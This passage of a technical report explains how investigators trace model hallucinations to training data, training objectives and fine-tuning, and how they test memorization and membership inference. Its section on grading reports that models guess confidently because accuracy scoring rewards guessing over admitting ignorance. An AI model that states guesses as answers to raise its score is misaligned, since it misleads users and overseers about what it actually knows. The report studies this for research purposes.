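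A failed OLMoTrace search doesn't rule out a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on pieces longer than 15, because every new name breaks the match. A model that paraphrases a page would cause the same problem.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that shape the answer

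*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark based on the plausible assumption that a model's factual answer comes from the training examples that state that fact. Gradient-based methods found those examples less precisely than BM25, which has no access to the model.

When a gradient method fails to find the documents that state a fact, the method may be bad, or the documents with the most influence may often not be the ones that state it. Chang and colleagues measured separately whether a passage states a fact and how much it influences the model, using 5,415 facts such as the country where Carleton College is located. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25,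 a keyword search method, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar, a gradient method, was better at finding passages that raised the probability. Many of TrackStar's passages only mentioned a common answer or a similar name, or stated the same relation for something else. The passages that stated the fact and those that raised the probability overlapped more in larger models and after longer training.

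This test measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which can differ from what it contributed during training. A page that taught the model a fact early on may add almost nothing when the model processes it again. So the result is good evidence that the passages stating a fact can differ from those influencing the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needed any of TrackStar's passages.

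Chang and colleagues also show that testing a method on a small set of candidates can greatly inflate its score. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 when each question came with only 300 wrong candidates, on a scale where 1 means that a fact-stating sentence always ranks first. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

### Testing influence functions with a filtered corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test methods for estimating which training examples shaped an answer. They trained one small GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts or grammatical patterns. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences presumably made the difference on these questions, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

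Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct statement minus its influence on a wrong one, such as "Paris is in France" against "Paris is in Germany". Up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences showed the right pattern for phrases such as "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best result was 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Both are still far above chance, since each search covered five million other sentences. TrackStar did best on facts and K-FAC on grammar, while plain gradient comparison was the weakest method.

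The sentences K-FAC ranked highest for Wikipedia facts resemble what Chang and colleagues found. Only 19 per cent named both entities in the fact, and 66 per cent named just one. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably rank highly because the cosine gives a short text as much weight as a long one.

These percentages depend on a strict definition of a hit. A sentence that mentions only Paris counts as a miss, even if it was among the sentences the researchers removed. Such sentences may well influence the answer by making "Paris" a more likely guess.

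The filtering also removed less knowledge than expected. On 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The full model knew about 660 of these facts, and the filtered model still knew about 400 of them, missing 261. It also gained about 160 facts that the full model had got wrong. To explain such gains, Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" let the model answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. If so, part of the answer key is wrong, and every method's score is too low.

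### Why gradient methods miss the evidence

Invented facts make a more reliable test of attribution methods because a model can only have learned them from the documents written to teach them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They varied how many documents taught each fact and added distractors, which were documents phrased like the test question but about something else.

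TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each function had one document, but it found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when each function had 50. Adding distractors reduced its score almost to zero. EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 per cent as the number of documents grew. BM25 did well throughout, but it works by matching words, which was unusually easy here because each function had a unique name.

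Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two design choices. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss, $-\log p$, also has almost no gradient at a token that the model already predicts confidently. They therefore replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

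When gradients are taken from the usual loss, the words that state a fact count less the better the model knows it. If the model gives the crucial word a probability of 0.99, that word's loss gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. For an uncertain filler word with a probability of 0.5, the loss gradient is half the log-odds gradient.

In one setting with distractors, plain gradient comparison found 1 per cent of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30 per cent, changing the loss instead raised it to 35 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 100 per cent.

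The more important test used the older benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding documents the model needed. Changing the loss increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Choosing only the top tokens made little difference here, so the evidence for the new loss is stronger than for any fixed number of tokens. Both tests concern fine-tuning, and the synthetic one uses single-token answers, so the gains may be smaller for long answers learned in pretraining.

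Averaging over whole documents has also worked poorly in pretraining. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic output in a small model. Dropping the most influential 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent, whereas penalising the most influential 2 per cent of tokens during training cut it to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level.

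### Evidence about a false claim

Some tools trace hallucinations without estimating any effect of training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) takes a false passage in a model's answer, assigns it an error type and a "mechanism", and searches 34,943 pieces of evidence from Wikipedia and official websites for those that bear on the claim. It ranked the right evidence first for 80 per cent of one model's false passages and 75 per cent of another's, compared with about 10 per cent for BM25.

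Liang calls HART's method causal tracing, but HART uses no training data, gradients or retraining, so it would return the same documents for any model that wrote the same false sentence. Those documents can usefully show the true answer, but the model may never have been trained on them.

The mechanism labels don't identify a cause either, because a classifier assigns them from the text alone. The classifier was right on 83.3 per cent of held-out examples, but always choosing the label "fabrication heuristic" would do about as well, because it covers about 84 per cent of the data.

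### Choosing a method by access and cost

Every method for estimating the effect of training data requires access to the data, or at least to the documents suspected of shaping the answer. The choice of method also depends on what else the developer has released and how much computing power the investigator has.

| Available | Method | Main cost | What a high rank means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | OLMoTrace or BM25 | Building an index once | The model could have learned the text there |
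| Corpus and a tested concept direction | Activation along the direction | Running the model on each document | The document expresses the concept |
| Corpus and final weights | TrackStar or K-FAC | Gradients for the whole corpus | The document is a candidate cause |
| Corpus and a full record of training | Trajectory method for the right optimizer | Processing the whole run again | The document probably mattered in that run |

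If the weights are secret but the type of network is known, an investigator can train a substitute model on the same data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, using the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of the data, added up the attribution scores in each subset, and measured how closely the ranking of these sums matched the ranking of the retrained models' outputs.

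For a small image network called ResNet-9, attribution using the network itself scored 0.32. Using a deeper network of the same design as a stand-in scored 0.28, while using a different design of about the same size as the deeper one scored 0.10. Matching the type of network therefore matters more than matching its size. Training the stand-in to imitate the target network's outputs barely helped.

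For GPT-2, a stand-in two thirds the size scored 0.165, almost as high as GPT-2 itself at 0.169. The gap is small mainly because GPT-2's own score was already low. The score also averages over retrained models, so it doesn't show whether the ranking is right for the one model that gave the false answer.

Because every ranking is so uncertain, these methods are best used to choose which documents to remove in a retraining test. An investigator can combine the top documents from a text search and a gradient method, retrain the model without them, and compare the result with a model retrained without a random group of the same size. For fine-tuning, this test is often affordable, and repeating it with different random seeds shows how much of the change is noise. For pretraining, a developer can restart from a late checkpoint, but this measures only the documents' effect after that point.

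None of this is possible without access to the training data. An outsider can at most test whether a particular text was in it.

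## Causes of false statements in the training objective and in fine-tuning

Training-data attribution ranks documents, but a false answer can also have a cause that isn't found in any single document. The fact may have been missing from the corpus, the developer may have scored lucky guesses above admissions of ignorance, or the fine-tuning data may have contained too many facts that were new to the model. Finding such causes requires comparing whole datasets or whole models.

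### Why a model errs even on clean data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model, before any fine-tuning, should produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no problem.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A test for the yes-or-no problem takes half its items from the training text and half at random from $E$. The language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement $x$ as valid if the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of generating it is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability that the model generates an error is

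$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a calibration error, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. If the valid statements it rejects make up a fifth of the training text and $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts a fifth of its probability on rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability within that fifth, because each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and the rest of the fifth falls on errors. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of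 mistake can occur on only half of the test.

The bound is only useful if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise rescaling the accepted statements' probabilities would lower the training loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because that reply is rare in its training text. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues say.

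A high $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ does not always mean that the training data lacks the relevant facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the spelling. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and answered correctly, so adding more documents about spelling would probably have been the wrong remedy.

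### Rare facts and the singleton rate

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. Suppose a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates the probability that the next mention will concern someone who has not yet appeared. The model cannot have learned that person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses would be wrong. In its best-known example, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore concludes that if 20 per cent of birthday facts occur only once in the training data, a base model should err on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts.

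With $N$ training examples and at least $|E_c|$ wrong answers to each question, the full result holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ when there are few birthday mentions. With $\text{sr}$ at 0.2 and perfect calibration, the minimum is 7.7 per cent for a million mentions and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

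The birthday errors that the theorem guarantees are about people who never appear in the training data. The singletons are only used to estimate how many such people there are, so finding that a fact occurs exactly once doesn't explain why the model got it wrong. A real model probably also fails to learn many facts that are mentioned only once, which would push its error rate above the bound. The rate is calculated over mentions rather than people, and the theorem weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, so a test with questions only about obscure people would give a much higher error rate.

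Kalai and colleagues assume that correct answers are random and unrelated to each other. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for the country a town is in, which a model can often guess from the town's name. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had no notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors and adds questions and "I don't know" replies.

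In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier bound on simple word-sequence models. As the share of facts seen only once went from 0 to 100 per cent, hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why hallucination didn't reach 100 per cent. In some cases, they could halve hallucination by giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples, though this worsened calibration, as the theorem predicts. The experiment did not include large neural networks.

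### Falsehoods the data repeats

Real corpora contain plenty of errors, and the training objective rewards a model for reproducing them. Suppose 70 pages complete a sentence with a misconception and 30 complete it correctly. If the model gives the misconception probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A model that always picks the most probable word will then state the misconception every time. It is perfectly calibrated to the text and still wrong.

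Kalai and colleagues assume clean training data, so their theorem does not cover errors that models copy from that data. They cite earlier studies in which models reproduced such errors, and note that later training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

An investigator with access to the corpus can count how often each version of a claim occurs. Searching for the false phrase alone isn't enough, because some matches will be pages that quote the misconception to refute it. The wording around each match also matters, since a model may repeat the falsehood only in similar contexts.

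### How grading rewards a guess

A theorem about base models can't explain why fine-tuned assistants still make things up, because fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to how developers grade the assistants. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

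They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer and 0 for declining. For a model whose answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score of answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive only if $p > t$. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Scoring rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
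|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| $t = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| $t = 0.75$ | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| $t = 0.9$ | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This shows that the benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much hallucination results. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights by itself, but it matters if developers train on a similar score or choose between models by leaderboard rank. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but says they encourage guessing.

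### Tests of the grading account

The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and included a case study of four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. Yet all four scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that declines everything.

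Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with their answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models decline slightly fewer questions. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule.

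Even if the models had no usable estimate of their own accuracy, that can't fully explain why they didn't follow the scoring rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't tell a model its chance of being right. Moon therefore supplied that number, telling the model, for instance, that a candidate answer was 80 per cent likely to be correct. The models still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring its threshold.

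These results are evidence against the proposed remedy, at least for small models, more than against the proposed cause. If accuracy scoring during training taught a model to guess, there is no reason to expect one sentence in a prompt to undo it. Training copies of a model under different penalties would test the cause directly. The closest example is work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Moon. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when penalties were high. Reinforcement learning can also overcorrect and produce a model that always declines to answer. The scoring rule used in training seems to change how often a model guesses, but none of these studies measures how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from accuracy scoring.

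### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning can also cause errors through its content. Human annotators, or another model, write the example answers, and these often contain facts the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what such examples do to Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers. If none was correct, they called the fact unknown. (By the standards of knowledge profiling, some of these facts may have been encoded but not recalled.)

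They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did harm. These are the percentages of test questions that three versions answered correctly:

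| Fine-tuned only on | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Reliably known facts, early stop | Reliably known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model always got right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Facts it sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Fine-tuning the model on new facts made it give wrong answers about unrelated facts that it had previously gotten right every time. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data. The best training material was facts the model had only partly learned before fine-tuning.

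Developers seldom fine-tune on bare trivia for 50 passes, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The model's accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from 82.0 to 79.5 per cent. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote the example answers to keep only claims the base model could consistently recall. This reduced hallucination in two open models and improved their refusals. The rewritten answers may also have taught the models to make fewer claims, which would itself reduce the number of errors.

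### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation is that a model trained to answer questions whose answers it hadn't learned picks up the habit of doing so. Another is that the network runs out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third, interference between similar names, and designed an experiment to distinguish the three. They trained the model on up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

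The model completely learned both the name-like places and the identifiers. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by at most 4 with identifiers. If limited capacity were the cause, both kinds should have done similar damage. At ten thousand facts, names of intermediate similarity caused intermediate damage.

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Let $k$ be the vector that represents a place name and $u_y$ the output direction for country $y$. Learning that a new place is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by roughly

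$$\eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' vectors. An identifier barely overlaps with Milan, so it does little harm.

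The evidence against a learned habit of guessing is weaker. A model could learn to guess when it sees a plausible name but not when it sees an identifier. The experiment also measured accuracy on facts the model had known, whereas the habit should mainly affect its responses to questions it can't answer. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. Both mechanisms probably operate, but on different questions.

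Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the loss of old facts by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts, but lost about 2 points on old ones instead of 15.

### Features that follow the share of new facts

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, looked for the damage inside the network. They fine-tuned three open models on seven data mixtures, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent unknown facts, and used existing sparse autoencoders to analyse the middle layer. They kept features whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts and which ranked among the most changed in all 1,000 resamples of the data. Depending on the model and the direction of the trend, 160 to 713 features met both criteria.

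Next they steered the model trained only on unknown facts, raising or lowering one feature at a time. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Trained on unknown facts | Same model, best feature steered | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1 | 22.7 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7 | 21.9 | 31.9 |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues report these gains as 19 to 40 per cent, but that is relative to a low starting point. In absolute terms, a single feature recovers 4 to 6 points, between a fifth and two fifths of the gap. The gains largely carried over to new questions. Steering features that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy.

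For the best features, 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered answers were ones that the model trained on known facts also got right. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning had blocked access to some facts without erasing them. That is plausible, but the gains were largest for questions about countries and capitals, and two of the best Llama features respond to places. Steering them might make the model more likely to name a country, which would produce more correct guesses because there are so few countries. Running the passage tests from knowledge profiling before and after fine-tuning would show more directly whether the facts were still there.

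The best interventions also pushed the features well past their levels in the model trained on known facts, so they did not simply undo the changes fine-tuning had made. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how the forgetting happens.

### Telling the causes apart

An investigator should check the question for errors before looking for a cause in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting typos into 5 per cent of the words in a standard knowledge test lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent.

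The most informative comparison is between the base model and the tuned model, with a few worked examples in the base model's prompt so that it gives short answers. If the base model reliably gets a fact right and the tuned model doesn't, the cause lies in later training. Intermediate checkpoints can narrow it down to a stage. In Moon's models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 points higher after training on human or machine preferences than after ordinary fine-tuning. The stages also used different data, so this comparison can identify the stage where overconfidence rose but can't explain the increase.

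When fine-tuning is the suspected cause of false statements, investigators can test it by varying the share of facts in the dataset that are new to the base model while keeping the dataset the same size. A version with only known facts serves as the control. Fine-tuning may interfere with existing knowledge or teach the model to guess, and these effects need separate tests. Accuracy on facts the base model knew measures the interference, and the rate of invented answers to unanswerable questions measures the guessing.

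*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested which products guess too much by rescoring their finished answers with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, so that answering improved the expected score only when confidence was above 80 per cent. Rescoring cannot show whether the original scoring caused the guessing, because that requires training models under different rules.

If the base model is wrong as well, the corpus can help to separate a missing fact from a copied falsehood. So can rewording the question, for an investigator without the corpus. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that many errors on standard tests change with the wording, which suggests guesses more than fixed misconceptions. These are the typical patterns:

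| Cause | Base model | Answers to reworded questions | Corpus | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or rare fact | Wrong | Vary | Few or no pages state the fact | Adding varied pages that state it |
| Copied falsehood | Wrong | Mostly agree | Many pages state the falsehood | Removing those pages |
| New facts in fine-tuning | Right | Either | Pages state the fact | Fine-tuning on known facts, or stopping earlier |
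| Scoring that rewards guesses | Unsure | Vary | Either | Training with a penalty for wrong answers |

A single false answer can have two causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The varying dates suggest that the model had no reliable memory of the birthday and guessed anyway. Training on more pages that state the date, or penalizing wrong answers during training, might have prevented the error.

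## Establishing that an output was memorized from training data

A correct birthday, phone number or paragraph from a novel doesn't by itself show that a model memorized it. The model may have produced it by chance. DeepSeek-V3 was plainly guessing when it gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and a guess like that can also be right. The text may be a common phrase that any fluent writer would produce, or a quotation so popular that the model learned it from pages other than the suspected one. Or the model may have copied it from the prompt. An investigator has to rule out these explanations before looking for the document or training choice behind the output.

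### How to measure reproduction

An output reproduces training text verbatim if it matches the text token for token, and near-verbatim if only a few tokens differ, for example when a model writes "Mom" where a book has "Mum".

The standard test, discoverable extraction, starts from a passage in the training data. The investigator splits the passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, then prompts the model with the prefix and generates a continuation by taking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as memorized if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

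With random sampling, though, the same prefix can produce the suffix on one try and not on the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. If $c$ is the prefix and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the tokens of the suffix, the probability that a single sample reproduces the whole suffix is

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

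With access to the token probabilities, an investigator can compute $q$ by running the model once over the passage, without drawing samples. For long texts, $q$ is small even when the model is confident in each token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, $q$ for 50 tokens is about 0.005.

In $n$ independent samples, the text appears at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 299 samples.

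The same formula applies to lucky guesses. A blind guess at four random digits has a 0.0001 probability of being right, so a model that makes 10,000 such guesses also has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once. A match is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the investigator reports how many samples it took.

### Why a match needs a comparison

Researchers can calculate how predictable a text in an artificial language should be. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a grammar with two million equally likely sentences. A model that has learned the grammar but no particular sentence needs about 20.9 bits, on average, to encode a sentence. A model that averages fewer bits on its training sentences must have stored something about them. Nobody can calculate this baseline for English,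 so investigators estimate it from comparable text that the model has never seen.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the false-positive rate of extraction for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training data ended and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after it ended. With suffixes of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, and the later passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 per cent, which came from a single match that turned out not to be new text.

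*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the usual minimum for claiming that a match shows memorization. A phone number is much shorter, so showing that one was memorized requires a separate comparison.

### A worked example with a phone number

Suppose the training data includes a page that lists a London physiotherapist with the number 020 7946 0482. Given the page's text up to the last four digits, the model completes them correctly with a probability of 0.30. (The person and all the figures are invented.)

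The baseline should be higher than 0.0001, the probability of guessing four digits at random, because many businesses choose numbers that are easy to remember, such as 2000 or 1234, and a model can learn that habit without having seen this number. The investigator therefore finds 999 physiotherapists whose practices opened after training ended, checks that their numbers don't appear on older pages, and repeats the test with each.

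| Test | Probability of the correct last four digits |
|---|---|
| Physiotherapist on the training page | 0.30 |
| Highest of the 999 new practices | 0.004 |
| Physiotherapist, number already in the prompt | 0.99 |
| Average new practice, number already in the prompt | 0.99 |

The comparison between the first two rows separates memory from guessing. In the procedure of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, if $k$ of $N$ controls score at least as high as the tested text, the p-value is

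$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

Here $k$ is 0 and $N$ is 999, so the p-value is 0.001. If the controls are comparable and the model had not memorized the number, the number would rank ahead of all of them only once in a thousand such tests. An investigator who tests 10,000 numbers at this level should still expect about ten false alarms.

The last two rows show no difference because the model can copy a number from the prompt whether or not it has seen that number before. Cooper and colleagues found the same when they asked the conversational version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others. Less obvious help in the prompt causes the same problem. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts success as memorization. It worked on a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a sentence that basketball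 player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

Even a clear difference between the first two rows doesn't identify the source. If the physiotherapist's number is also in three online directories, the model may have learned it from those.

### Models trained with and without a text

A more direct test keeps the text and changes the model. Counterfactual memorization compares models that had the text $x$ in their training data $D$ with models that did not:

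$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(\theta, x) \mid x \in D] - \mathbb{E}[M(\theta, x) \mid x \notin D]$$

$M$ is a score such as $q$, and each average covers several models trained on different subsets of the data. If models trained with the physiotherapist's page average 0.30 and those trained without it average 0.001, the counterfactual memorization is 0.299. A common phrase scores high in both groups, so the difference is close to zero. The difference is also close to zero for a memorized quotation if the researchers remove only one of its many copies.

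A developer can prepare for such tests by planting random strings in the training data. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues proposed measuring the result by exposure. The investigator ranks the planted string among all $|R|$ strings of the same format by the probability the model gives them:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

With four random digits there are 10,000 possibilities. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, and if it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 bit. A random string that the developer never planted reaches $k$ bits with a probability of about $2^{-k}$, because the model can't guess random digits from the numbers people tend to choose. A high rank is weaker evidence for a real phone number, whose digits were not drawn at random.

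Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted text on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text, then trained counterparts the same way but added book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, texts with many copies are not inherently easier to predict, on average, than texts with none, whereas on the web they might be.

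In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the model to recover a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the rest. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. The choice of measure also mattered, since planted Wikipedia passages were measurably more probable at 4 copies, but exact reproduction rose only at 16.

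The same number of copies also left weaker traces when the corpus was five times larger. When Wei and colleagues planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. So finding a text in the corpus, even several times, doesn't establish that the finished model has memorized it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigns to it. Investigators may use it when a developer keeps its corpus secret, even if the model never reproduces the text. The simplest method predicts that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low, but a text that is easy to predict can have low loss even if the model has never seen it.

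A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for this by training many reference models with the text and many without it. It then asks which group the loss $\ell$ of the model under investigation fits better:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \in D)}{p(\ell \mid x \notin D)}$$

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to measure how well membership inference works. With one pass through the data, as is common in large training runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, where 0.5 is chance. It did not rise steadily with model size. Training a small model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. Success at membership inference did not correlate with whether the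 model would reproduce the text, so neither test can replace the other.

These researchers used 128 reference copies, more than an outsider could train of a commercial model, so most investigators are left with the weaker methods. Some papers had reported scores of around 0.8 for those methods, but Hayes and colleagues explain that such tests often took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. A classifier can then score well from recent names and events alone, without using the model. A difference in source has the same effect. If the members are novels and the non-members are news reports, a classifier can separate them by style alone.

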